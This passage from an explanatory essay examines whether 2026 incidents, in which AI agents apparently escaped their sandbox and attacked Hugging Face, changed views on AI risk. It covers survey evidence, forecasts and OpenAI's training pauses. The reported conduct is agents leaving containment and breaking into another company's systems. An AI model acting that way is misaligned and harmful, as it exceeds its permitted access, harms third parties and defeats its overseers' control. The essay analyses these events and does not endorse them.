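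METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose a review of this kind would return "low" in 90% of cases where the risk is low and in 60% of cases where it is high. A "low" verdict would then be only 1.5 times as likely when the risk is low as when it is high. It would reduce a concerned person's probability of high risk from 20% to about 14%, and would barely change the estimate of a sceptic who was already at 0.1%.

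### Sceptics, forecasters and the public

Sceptics could accept that the incidents had happened without changing their minds. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose company was the victim, complained that OpenAI had neglected a basic precaution. He told Fortune that keeping close watch on agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring". Narayanan and Kapoor's view already allowed for agents that escape and are caught by security staff. The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project had also said in advance that a developer disabling a power-seeking AI would hardly change their median estimate, so a sceptic whose estimate barely moved in 2026 would be consistent with that forecast.

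In a debate on 27 November, Ege Erdil, one of the critics who called the case for doom unfalsifiable, gave about a 20% chance that AI would set off an intelligence explosion and become better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040 (Dwarkesh Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). These estimates cover how soon powerful AI might arrive, but not how dangerous it would be. Both were given after the incidents, so on their own they can't show whether the incidents changed his views.

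*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an experiment at Harvard on 11 March, four months before the disclosures. Audience members answered the same survey questions before and after a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to Soares in a 35-minute conversation, after which the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. On average, their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The increase was concentrated among those who knew least about the subject.

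| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The four groups started from similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain the newcomers' rise. The result for experts depends on two people who lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance. The study also reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which compares a general upward drift with random changes of mind and is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

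Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, which had no control group that heard a different talk. Some people may have raised their answers because they sensed what he hoped for. The audience was also unusual, with a median estimate of about 50% before the talk, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The comparison between newcomers and the well informed is more useful than the overall rise because both groups heard the same talk.

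The simplest explanation is that well-informed people had heard the arguments before, so the talk gave them little new evidence. The July 2026 incident, by contrast, was news to everyone, though experts might still have changed their views less than the public if they had already expected something like it.

Kestin and Soares also used an older question whose wording allows comparison over time. It asks whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of US voters agreed that it should, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 student survey. These groups differed by about 30 points before any of the incidents, so a poll taken after July 2026 can show a change in opinion only when compared with an earlier poll of the same population. Even then, it wouldn't measure how likely people think extinction is, because someone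 can think it very unlikely and still call reducing the risk a priority, given how bad extinction would be.

### Did the incidents cause the changes?

The incidents' effect is hard to isolate because AI progress was unusually fast in the same months. In mathematics, djbinder's LessWrong analysis *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Someone who became more worried in this period might have been reacting to the break-ins, the proofs or both.

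The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is a clear case of the second kind. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published on 13 November, Patel instead expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. Patel's view changed on timing. The change may imply more danger, since people would have less time to prepare, but it can be explained without the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

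OpenAI gave reasons for its first pause besides the attack. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that Altman stressed that "model progress is now extremely rapid" when he announced the pause. The company also cited the hacking ability of Astra, which had taken no part in the attack. OpenAI would therefore probably have slowed some work in August even if its agents had never left their sandbox, but it might not have stopped the code-running research that it halted at once in July.

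Amodei's case is similar. In June, before any of the disclosures, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could respond. According to Day's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei wrote in September that he had become convinced over the previous few months. The incidents happened in those months, but Anthropic's own models were also taking over more of its research. The attack gave him a vivid example, and may have persuaded his rivals more than him.

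The second pause is the best evidence that an incident changed a decision. According to OpenAI's dates, training stopped on the day of the escape. The company linked the pause to the escape and resumed training on 1 October, once it had repaired and tested the relevant defences. A general worry about fast progress would not explain either date.

Changes in belief are harder to trace. If a concerned person's odds tripled over these months, the increase alone would not show whether the incidents or the mathematics caused it. Asking people for their reasons helps a little, though they often cannot tell which of two alarming things changed their minds. A better test would give a random half of a group an account of the break-ins and the other half an account of the proofs, then compare their estimates. That would work only with people who had heard of neither, and at Harvard the people who knew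 least changed their estimates most, so the result would probably exaggerate the effect on experts.
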